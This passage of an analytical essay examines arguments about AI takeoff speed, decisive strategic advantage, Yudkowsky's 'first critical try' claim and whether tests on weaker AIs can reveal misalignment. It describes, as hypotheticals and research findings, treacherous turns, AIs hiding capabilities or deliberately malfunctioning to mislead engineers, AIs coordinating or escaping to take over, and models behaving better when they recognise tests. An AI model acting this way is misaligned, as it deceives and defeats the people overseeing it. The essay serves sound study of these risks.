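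A lead in technology must then become power over other people, and the historical evidence on this is mixed. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. One commenter on Grace's post thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. Others discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. The Spaniards had help from local rebels and from the diseases they brought. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known as an AI forecaster, answered that an AI could also get help, by advising or manipulating one human faction against the others. The conquests show that a small group can win without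 matching its opponents' resources, although the epidemics make it hard to tell how much the Spaniards owed to better technology.

Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's 2012 workshop, argued in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest share of the world's output even if it became 10,000 times more productive. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm would be to steal everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

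### Christiano's alternative

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, developed this into the best-known case for gradual change. Under his test, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

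Christiano's use of "slow" can mislead readers of Bostrom. His slow takeoff could take only a few years, which would make it moderate on Bostrom's scale. He also measured the economy, while Bostrom measured the ability of the most advanced system. The essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021 has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano argued that the disagreement is mainly about the years before superintelligence. If weaker AIs are already transforming the economy during those years, dramatic change comes earlier than if one system appeared suddenly in an otherwise normal world.

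Christiano's main argument is that before anyone can build a very useful machine, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one that was already quite useful. Similarly, before there is an AI that is excellent at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and its effects should show. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

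Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give this warning. Governments might take years to approve self-driving cars that already worked, so useful AI could exist without adding much to output. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. And some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, have no useful weaker version that comes first.

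Yudkowsky's favourite example was the change from chimpanzees to humans, which took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Scaled to the history of AI since 1955, that is about one year. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it had left unused some simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI companies constantly look for such changes because the improvements make them money. Yudkowsky granted that AI should develop somewhat differently for this reason, but did not think the difference justified a confident forecast of gradual progress.

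Christiano's reply is strongest for abilities that many competitors are already trying to improve. It is weaker for an ability that nobody measures or sells, because companies could miss an easy improvement for years, much as evolution did.

### Can a slow takeoff still produce one winner?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a slow takeoff would probably leave several powerful AI projects. Companies would license their systems to customers, and competitors would have time to catch up. This would help preserve the existing balance of power, and a single failure or treacherous turn would matter less.

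In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and he believed the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. With the speedup, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, so a company could keep its discoveries to itself for long enough. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

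Christiano objected that a project that kept its discoveries to itself would grow more slowly than projects that sold what they made, because it would need chips, energy, data and other people's inventions, and would have to trade to get them.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a different mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 30 secret ideas and the field produces 10 a year, the company is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. It could manage this if it made nearly all its own progress, since its rate of discovery would then speed up along with its rivals'. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would benefit from most of the acceleration too, and its lead in time would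 shrink sharply.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still considered a decisive strategic advantage possible in a slow takeoff. He thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. One commenter asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, in which case the correction would matter less. Kokotajlo said that it might, and that one could probably build a better model on that basis. So the outcome depends on how much of its progress a leading company makes by itself, which also determines how close it is to Bostrom's crossover.

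### What it would take to measure the feedback

Now that AI systems do some AI research, people can look for the feedback directly. The share of research that an AI does measures optimization power but not recalcitrance, which depends on how much faster the next system improves as a result. Even a large share can speed up research only modestly, because the remaining work or the wait for computing time limits the pace. If an AI did a quarter of the steps in a project instantly and people still had to do the rest one after another, the project would run only a third faster, and at half the steps it would run only twice as fast.

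Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, models takeoff using quantities that are easier to define than intelligence. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. The model estimates how much more "effective compute", a measure combining the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms, developers need to get from 20% to 100%. Assuming human-level AI by 2100, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff lasting under three months at about 10%, under a year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%. He called these probabilities unstable and not robust.

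One reason for the short times was that he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of the research that improves it. When he measured instead from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research, the 10% probability applied to a takeoff of under a year. Much of the apparent speed therefore depends on the starting point chosen. These figures are forecasts based on a model and one person's judgement, so they do not measure recalcitrance, but they make it possible for later data to contradict Bostrom's equation.

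*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's agenda-setting paper for the research group Forethought, argues that even without recursive self-improvement, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They think this would hold even if companies soon stopped increasing their computing power and algorithms improved more slowly than they do now. On this view, very fast change does not depend on the unknown shape of the recalcitrance curve, though whether a single AI could leave everyone else behind within weeks still does.

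Cotton-Barratt and Ord noted that a slower takeoff also leaves time for safety work in which each step depends on the one before. But in the kind of decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, researchers would have only about a month to deal with what would ordinarily be a year of technological change.

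## The claim that there is only one attempt

If a takeoff lasts for years, people will have some time to notice and correct mistakes. That seems to conflict with the third step of MIRI's argument, that nobody could correct an alignment failure in the first AI able to disempower humanity. Yudkowsky has made this claim for about twenty years, but his reasons have changed. The earliest version depended on a sudden jump in intelligence, while the later ones mostly do not.

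### How the claim developed

A 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) compares plans for avoiding disaster by how many people have to cooperate. A local plan works if one group succeeds, a majoritarian plan needs most people, and a unanimous plan needs everyone. Yudkowsky thought the right plan for AI depended on whether there would be a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for the world depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were most likely, and concluded that "someone must get Friendly AI right on the first try", before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

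He added that if no sharp jump occurred, it should be possible to switch to a plan for making most AIs friendly. So in 2008 the claim that there is only one attempt was conditional on a jump. He planned for a jump partly because technical work done to prepare for one would still be useful if AI grew slowly, while a plan that relied on slow growth would fail catastrophically if there was a jump.

The phrase "first critical try" appears in point 3 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, quotes the point at length in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). For Yudkowsky, the critical try comes when an AI first operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, and he gives five examples of such an AI. Two involve an AI improving itself or building something smarter. The others are an AI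 that has permission to build a nanosystem, one that could get onto the Internet and pay someone to assemble the ingredients for one, and one that can manipulate people as if they were machinery.

His reason is that people cannot learn from an error that kills them. He imagined that humanity could go back four years and try again every time an AI destroyed everything, and thought that in a hundred years, or about 25 attempts, it would find out which ideas worked. On this account, people are capable of solving alignment, but they would normally solve a problem like it by failing repeatedly.

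In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets one shot at "the real test". *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), a reply to Collier's review of the book, quotes a summary of the book which states that failure on the first try would be catastrophic and that nobody understands AI minds well enough to avoid it. The summary compares the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on his first try.

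*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the most detailed account. Yudkowsky breaks the problem into several "curses", features of a project that make failure more likely or harder to repair. Engineers can work against a curse but cannot remove it, just as wings keep an aeroplane up without making it weightless. The curse of ruin means a bad enough failure leaves nothing to try again with. He separates this from the curses of rapidity, novelty and inaccessibility, the last of which applies to anything its makers can no longer reach and repair.

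### Speed, irreversibility and novelty

People who say there is only one attempt may mean any of three things. A failure may happen too fast for anyone to react. It may be irreversible, because it removes the people or equipment needed for another try. Or the decisive case may differ in some important way from everything before it. The 2026 essay's three main examples each combine these properties differently.

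NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had planned for such problems by enabling it to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

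The engineers lost Viking 1 because the error destroyed their only means of correcting errors. Events did not move too fast for them, and the lander was not especially novel after six years of operation, although the update was new. The equivalent error in AI would be a flaw that makes a system resist or evade its makers' attempts to change it.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked unnoticed through a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Novelty was important here because, although NASA had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

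Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. The French command left a gap at the Ardennes forest because it expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would leave time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell. Speed was essential even though the invasion took days, because it only had to be faster than the French response. The war was also partly novel. France had fought Germany before, but the experience had given its generals some confident beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

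| Case | Too fast for a response? | Irreversible? | Novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | No, the error blocked the response | Yes, for this lander | Only slightly |
| Mars Observer | No, but nobody saw the problem develop | Yes, for this probe | Yes |
| Maginot Line | Yes | Yes, for the French government of the time | Partly |
| Asteroid approaching Earth | Depends on the warning time | Yes, if it hits | Depends on earlier practice |

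Only irreversibility is clearly present in the first three cases, and even there, whether a failure can be reversed depends on who suffers it. NASA could build other spacecraft, and France's allies eventually drove the Germans out. If an AI disempowered all of humanity, there would be no outside group to reverse it.

A reader commenting on the essay asked what "one-shot" means if it applies to a giant asteroid that will soon hit the Earth. If the term only means that extinction is irreversible, it applies to every extinction risk and adds nothing. The reader also asked whether deflecting a small asteroid would count as a first try at deflecting a large one. If it would, one could also say that humanity's first try at surviving AI was GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

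One reply distinguished a critical try from a time limit. If people can launch a mission against an asteroid, see it miss and launch another before the asteroid arrives, they face a deadline, and the number of attempts depends on how fast they work. But if they build a shield close to the Earth, which they can only test when the asteroid hits it, they face a critical try, because if the shield fails they have no time to build a second. The reply put launching a superintelligence in the same category as the shield, since the AI itself could stop anyone from launching another.

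Another reply suggested calling an attempt "firsty" to the degree that it differs from all previous attempts put together. Launching the first rocket into orbit is very firsty. Sending a new crew to the space station in a type of capsule that has already made the trip ten times is not, although the crew could still die. Whether an attempt is critical depends on what happens if it fails, while how firsty it is indicates how much earlier attempts are likely to help. Someone can therefore accept that superintelligence is a critical try and still hope that it won't be very firsty.

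The war example also shows that having one attempt does not make failure likely. A commenter pointed out that Germany had only one attempt too, and its plan worked. A misaligned AI trying to take over could also have only one attempt. In *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, people catch a misaligned AI on what another commenter called its first critical try. The AI would have had a better chance of escaping notice if it could have gone back and tried again.

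### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith begins *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* with a similar doubt about the phrase. Any act can be called a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would lead to disaster if false. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water assumes it contains no deadly poison, and would not live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe. People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, after practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough.

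So the phrase shows very little without some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely and that people cannot learn enough beforehand to make it unlikely. Carlsmith adds that not knowing whether an AI is safe is different from having to do something clever to make it safe. An AI might not develop a tendency to deceive its makers, and they would then survive even if they had never learned how to prevent one. It would still be reckless to rely on this without knowing.

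He then says that humanity's survival first depends on AIs' choices when they gain a decisive strategic advantage. He extends Bostrom's term to groups of AIs and distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Most discussions of the critical try are about this situation. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid it, and should try to, by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology so that the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system. Avoiding it would be difficult if one AI could gain a great deal of power very quickly, for example by copying or improving itself.

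A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to arrange it. This is harder to avoid than a single AI with that power, because the obvious defence against one powerful AI is to use others. A company facing a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent AI to protect its computers, and another to supervise an assistant whose work people can't follow. As such systems come to hold more of the world's power, they may together become stronger than everyone else. People could rely more on AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, or prevent the AIs from communicating in secret. Carlsmith thinks this could help with AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts that people could keep it up against much smarter ones.

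The other two kinds involve no coordination. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and begins copying itself onto servers in one country, and another AI later does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People might be able to contain either escape but not both. Carlsmith uses the term "short-term correlation advantage" for cases where disempowering humanity takes a burst of such attempts within a short time. Many AIs are unlikely to act at the same moment by chance, but a war or natural disaster could give many of them a reason to seize power at once, and one AI's visible rebellion could encourage others. Preventing the AIs from communicating would not remove this danger, so he considers it harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

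The AIs have a long-term correlation advantage if humanity would lose control even when their attempts were spread over a long period. This is worse for humanity than a short-term advantage, because more loosely correlated misbehaviour would be enough for humanity to lose control. But it is also easier to avoid, since people who have six months between two escapes, instead of a few days, have more time to deal with the first before the second begins.

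The kinds that are harder to avoid also require more to go wrong. With a unilateral advantage, one misaligned AI is enough, while the other three kinds require many AIs to make a similar choice. Carlsmith also notes that a takeover attempt would succeed only with some probability, so there may be no precise moment when an AI gains an advantage. Each new system might have a slightly better chance than the last. In that case, several tries are critical to different degrees, and people may not know when the first one is happening.

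A comment under his essay describes another possibility, in which people lose control before any AI or group of AIs could take over. People might start a process that they could stop but won't, perhaps because competitors would then overtake them. The commenter thought this was the most likely way for things to start going wrong, and that AIs would gain a decisive advantage later, if at all.

### Whether the claim needs a hard takeoff

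Collier argues that the claim makes sense only if there is a sharp break in AI progress. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one shot, because they can study each generation of systems and correct its faults in the next. In her view, the book's claim rests on an unstated premise that today's AIs are too different from a future superintelligence for anyone to learn about it by studying them. She also complains that the book hardly explains why a fast takeoff is likely.

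Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answers that Collier has confused whether earlier experience is useful with whether there is more than one attempt. *Contra Collier on IABIED* compares superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one mission. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier space flights that is relevant to this one, but they still get one shot, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AIs would help, but says that failures in that period would be failures at related and probably easier goals. If an AI tries to take over and fails, its makers may learn something, but they still have no experience with one that could have succeeded.

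Harms also denies that the book relies on recursive self-improvement. The book's fictional AI, Sable, cannot improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity, and he says the authors wrote the story this way to show that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait for a suitable day to act together, which would be a coordination advantage in Carlsmith's terms.

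Collier replied in the comments that her wording about an intelligence explosion was too extreme and inaccurate. She maintained that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI about as generally capable as a person.) She pointed out that Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and comes out with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter replied that earlier systems in the story had already considered avoiding retraining, and that Sable was simply the first one clever enough to succeed. But a participant who disputed some of her details still agreed that Sable's way of thinking changes suddenly and that this breaks the company's oversight methods.

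Collier's stronger objection was that Harms had built the ability to take over the world into his definition. He had written that if people accidentally build a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, it will take over the world. Collier accepted that this is true by definition, but not that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of it. Whether an AI can take over depends on the world it faces as well as its own abilities. The biologists she asked were very sceptical that an AI could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow experiments. There might be a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat everyone, and what people do in that period would matter a great deal. An article in Lawfare also lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

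This is a good objection to the book's certainty, and it fits Carlsmith's view that people might prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage. But it does not show that a gradual takeoff would give people more than one critical try. If AIs ever become able to take over, the first serious failure after that is final, however slowly they gained that ability.

Another commenter on Harms's reply made the more radical objection that there may never be a critical try. Suppose people genetically engineer their children for higher intelligence. Each generation is a little more capable than the last and gradually gets more of the important jobs and more of the wealth. Eventually these people control the world, but nobody ever built "the superhuman". The commenter expected control to pass to AIs in the same way, with no single release that had to be perfectly aligned. After Microsoft's Bing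 chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly in public, developers could correct the fault in later systems.

Someone replied that the point of no return could come long before anyone noticed a takeover. Other commenters on the same page had argued that stopping AI development would be very expensive because so much of the stock market's value now depended on it. The person replying noted that this had not been true five years earlier and asked whether the situation would be better or worse in another five. If that person is right, a gradual change can become irreversible without any single decision that counts as the attempt. The danger would remain, but "get it right on the first try" would be poor advice because nobody could tell which try was meant.

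Yudkowsky answers the argument from gradual progress by saying that a continuous process can still end in a final failure. The Mars Observer spacecraft traveled gradually toward Mars and was still lost. The German army entered France one battalion after another, but once the first battalion came out of the Ardennes, France had no time to rebuild the Maginot Line before the second arrived. He also argues that having many chances at the parts of a project does not mean having many chances at the whole. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe, but the company fails if it runs out of money before it finds a good one.

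These examples show that continuity is not enough for safety, but none of them shows that AI progress will leave too little time. One commenter proposed comparing how fast a system goes wrong with how fast people can correct it. France misjudged both speeds. Viking 1 became impossible to correct, and nobody started correcting the Mars Observer because nobody could see the problem. On this view, a hard takeoff is one way for a system to go wrong faster than people can correct it, but concealment or a broken means of control can also prevent timely correction at any speed.

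A hard takeoff is therefore not necessary for the claim, but it makes the claim much stronger. If ability, measured in arbitrary units, doubles once a year and a company finishes a new system every three months, each system is about 19% more capable than the previous one. The last system that could not take over is then probably quite similar to the first that could. If ability doubles every week instead, the next system is about 8,000 times as capable, so the critical try would involve a system very different from earlier ones. Governments and rival companies would also have no time to strengthen their defences against it, which makes a unilateral advantage much more likely.

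The speed of takeoff also affects the number of critical tries. The 2008 chapter treated success on the first try as enough, because people could then ask a friendly superintelligence for help with later problems. This reasoning works best if the first AI quickly gains so much power that no later one can threaten it. In a slower takeoff, several companies might each build systems capable of joining or leading a takeover, and every new generation could be another critical try. A commenter on the 2026 essay expected more than one critical try even during an intelligence explosion, since each generation of AIs would build the next.

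The same commenter noted that two independent tries, each with a one in three chance of failure, would have about a 56% chance of at least one failure (1 − (2/3)² = 5/9). If people learned enough from the first success to reduce the second risk to one in nine, that chance would fall to about 41%. More time could reduce the risk of each try, but it could also let more companies try, including companies that had learned nothing from the others.

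## Whether experiments on weaker systems can teach enough

Before a critical try, developers can experiment only on AIs that could not take over the world. The fourth step of MIRI's argument is that these experiments will not teach developers enough about an AI that could. If this step is wrong, developers can prepare for their one attempt by practising on safer versions of the task until the remaining risk is small.

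### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AIs gradually take on jobs such as driving trucks and flying military drones. Occasionally a truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgment, and engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. Over the years people come to believe, based on good data, that smarter AIs are safer. Meanwhile, a research group is testing a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep it from doing harm. Its behaviour also improves as it gets smarter, and the researchers eventually let it out, with disastrous results.

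In this story, smarter AIs really are safer over the whole range that anyone has tested, but the trend reverses beyond that range. Bostrom calls this reversal a treacherous turn and writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." While the AI is weak, it cooperates, because its makers would retrain or switch off an AI that openly resisted them. Once they can no longer stop it, it starts to pursue its own goals. An AI that shared its makers' goals would also have cooperated in the sandbox, so good test results don't show which kind of AI they have built.

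Yudkowsky makes the same point by describing a lender who tests someone with ten dollars before trusting them with a billion. Even a dishonest borrower has a reason to repay the ten dollars, since doing so might lead to a bigger loan.

Repeated tests may add little, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a lender thinks there is an 80% chance that a borrower is honest, a 10% chance that the borrower steals any money within reach, and a 10% chance that the borrower is a patient thief who waits for a large sum. If the borrower repays a ten-dollar loan, the lender can rule out the impulsive thief, and the chance of honesty rises to 80/90, or about 89%. A hundred more ten-dollar loans leave it at 89%, because honest people and patient thieves both repay every time. To learn more, the lender would need another kind of evidence, such as insight into how the borrower thinks. But if the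 lender had initially given the patient thief only a 0.1% chance, a few repaid loans would have made honesty almost certain.

So the argument depends on a misaligned AI being patient. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that it would be, because an AI with almost any goal could better achieve it if its programmers believed it was friendly. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore show no sign of misalignment until it was nearly certain to win. It might also hide how capable it was, including whether it understood its situation well enough to deceive anyone.

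Bostrom adds that even a failed test could mislead engineers. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its makers to build another with much the same goals. It could then malfunction on purpose, in a way that makes the engineers think they have discovered something important about AI. They would trust their next system more, although the discovery was worthless. Only a very sophisticated AI could carry out such a plan, but the possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by studying its failures.

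### New options and new versions

A treacherous turn can also happen without any deceit during the tests. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to answer questions helpfully, be pleasant and make money, and the sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves. Then the AI becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. The AI had the same goal during the earlier tests, but it did not yet have this option.

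Yudkowsky uses human evolution as a real example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a very long time the desires that evolved mostly led people to do so. Then people invented contraception and could satisfy some of those desires without having children. Someone who studied only early humans would have had little reason to predict this. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky notes that this change came late and quickly, after human abilities had already been growing for a long time.

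Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear only once an AI is fairly capable, as deceiving its makers does. If we guess that deception is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the problems of superintelligence will first arise after it. He accepts that researchers could try to produce the later problems on purpose in weaker systems. For this to be enough, they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise naturally. He thinks one situation may be especially hard to reproduce, in which an AI has a real chance of replacing its makers and knows it. Researchers can stage such a chance for a weak AI and train the AI not to take it, but he expects this training to produce superficial fixes that fail in a much more intelligent system.

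Self-modification makes things worse because the system that passed the tests may no longer be the one that is running. Developers could test every new version, but small gaps in their tests would add up. Suppose one rewrite in a thousand damages an AI's goals and the tests catch 90% of these. Then one rewrite in ten thousand does undetected damage, and the chance of having none after 10,000 rewrites is about 37%. This assumes that the rewrites are independent and that the tests stay equally good. The chance is lower if each version is also better at recognising tests than the one before, though it may be higher if a later version can find and repair earlier damage.

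### The case for learning from weaker AIs

The best-known reply to *AGI Ruin* is Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts much of the danger Yudkowsky describes. He thinks AIs could permanently disempower people in an abrupt coup, and that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may have no commercial reason to solve it in time. He also agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he disagrees that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. He complains that Yudkowsky often shifts between these last two claims.

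Christiano thought researchers could already do useful work by building small models of alignment failures and setting standards for understanding an AI's internals, even if nobody could yet meet those standards. In his view, the lack of a commercial incentive for this work makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

He answered the claim that half the problems appear after deception by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, and the other problems they missed don't matter. If they solve it, the AI no longer hides the other problems, so they can study those too. This answers the worry that deception conceals other faults well, but it answers the worry about timing less completely, because some faults might not exist until the AI is already dangerous, even if it is honest.

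Christiano also doubted that an AI could easily hide its abilities while it waited, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which works against any system that holds back. He expected developers to keep training an AI as it improved, rather than train it at a low level of intelligence and then suddenly rely on that training at a very high one. He therefore considered natural selection a weak comparison, since nobody was steering it. He thought a better one might be breeders who select animals for friendliness and check every generation. He thought such a programme applied to people would probably work throughout the present range of human ability, though it might fail far beyond it.

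Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research, had privately written a similar list of objections. In a comment on Christiano's post, he suggested that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, as children generally do, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and try again. Marks also thought that some alignment problems would get in the way of commercial uses. An electricity company, for instance, could not use an AI to run its power grid if the AI kept doing unsafe things.

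Other critics have extended this into an argument about the years in which AIs are close to human level. One of them, debating Yudkowsky under a later MIRI essay, distinguished the level of ability at which AIs begin to plot against people from the level at which they could defeat everyone. These levels need not be close together, since individual people are clever enough to plot against others but very few could overpower humanity.

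If AIs start plotting against people at a capability level far below the one they would need to win, researchers can study the plotting in AIs too weak to succeed and check whether their attempts to prevent it work. If plotting starts far above that level, people will for a time have AIs that are more capable than they are and are not working against them, and could use these AIs to do alignment research. In the worst case, AIs start plotting and become able to win at almost the same time. This is more likely in a fast takeoff, because AIs would pass through all the levels between the two points in days or weeks.

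The same critic thought that a window of about three years with near-human AIs would make a takeover roughly a third as likely. Another estimated that, with a moderate effort to prevent scheming, there was about a 60% chance that AIs would not start scheming before they surpassed the best human experts. Neither figure comes from a model that anyone can check, but they show why these critics thought MIRI had left out something important by moving straight from today's AIs to superintelligence.

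### Learning enough

Yudkowsky answers this as he answers other arguments from gradual progress, by saying that more time with weaker systems does not remove the final step to a system powerful enough to destroy humanity. Whether AI takes a day or a decade to reach that point, researchers can learn beforehand only from systems that are too weak to do so.

His critic agreed that the risk could never be zero, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was making a stronger claim, that the lessons would probably fail. Conditions always differ somewhat between a test and real use, yet a machine built in America normally works in Australia. The fact that nobody can test a safety method on a powerful AI therefore doesn't show that the method will fail there. To show that, one has to identify which difference will cause the failure.

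One difference does seem especially worrying. A sufficiently capable AI could work out whether its chance to take over is real, and behave differently when it is. Another participant in the debate compared this to a satellite that has separate software for tests and for launch. Engineers can run only the test software before launch, so even successful tests leave some of the software that will control the satellite in space unexamined. Researchers might be able to build fake opportunities that even a very intelligent AI could not recognise, but the participant doubted that they could.

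Yudkowsky thought there would also be many smaller differences. As an illustration, he supposed that two dozen things change when AIs become powerful enough to kill everyone. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine and reproduce six more, which leaves six that nobody foresaw. He said everyone would die if those six changes made a third of the researchers' solutions fail, even if the rest still worked.

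Another commenter objected that this depends on how the solutions fit together. Suppose there are three, each with a two-thirds chance of working, and their failures are independent. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If any one of them is enough, as when any of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The monitors' failures would probably not be independent, because an AI that had learned to fool one might well fool the others. But the difference between 30% and 96% shows that the conclusion depends heavily on details that Yudkowsky's illustration leaves out.

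In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky makes clear that he thinks experiments can teach people something, but not enough. Some people take him to mean that experiments are useless, and one of his defenders compared this misunderstanding to a conversation between two painters. One asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and the other replies that selling paintings brings in money, which doesn't address whether they will make enough.

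Christiano and Marks had been replying to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. But he also gives several reasons there why the information will be of limited use, so it is easy to see why readers took him to be making the stronger claim. The later wording is clearer, but it changes what he has to show. Several readers of the essay pointed out that if the question is whether people will learn enough, someone has to estimate how much they will learn and how much they need. Having only one attempt makes a shortfall much more serious, but it doesn't determine whether there will be one.

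Yudkowsky argues that the change from weak AIs to superintelligence must be far greater than the change from a vacuum chamber to space, and that developers understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood physics. Both claims are plausible. But developers can keep adjusting and retesting an AI until shortly before it becomes dangerous, whereas NASA could not send engineers to the Mars Observer after launch. It is hard to say how much this makes up for the developers' poorer understanding.

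Yudkowsky (2016) had a similar worry a decade earlier, when he responded to someone who considered the difficulty of alignment an empirical question. He was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before it mattered. If simple learning systems behaved badly, for example, one side could say that more capable ones would not, and the other could reply that the world might end before they found out.

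### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since then, developers have built AIs that can carry out long tasks, write about their own situation and sometimes mislead people, so researchers can now check some parts of the disagreement directly.

One of these is whether AIs can tell when someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They used 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

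However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models behaved better if they seemed to recognise a test and worse if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests more often.

This is evidence that the satellite's switch already exists in a crude form. It does not show that o3 was waiting for a chance to take over, since a model can behave better in tests without any long-term plan. The result also gives some support to Marks, because the models recognised tests clumsily enough for researchers to catch them and measure the effect. The researchers could do this because the models wrote out much of their reasoning. A far more capable AI might recognise tests without revealing it in writing, which would make a fall from 13% to 0.4%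 much harder to interpret.

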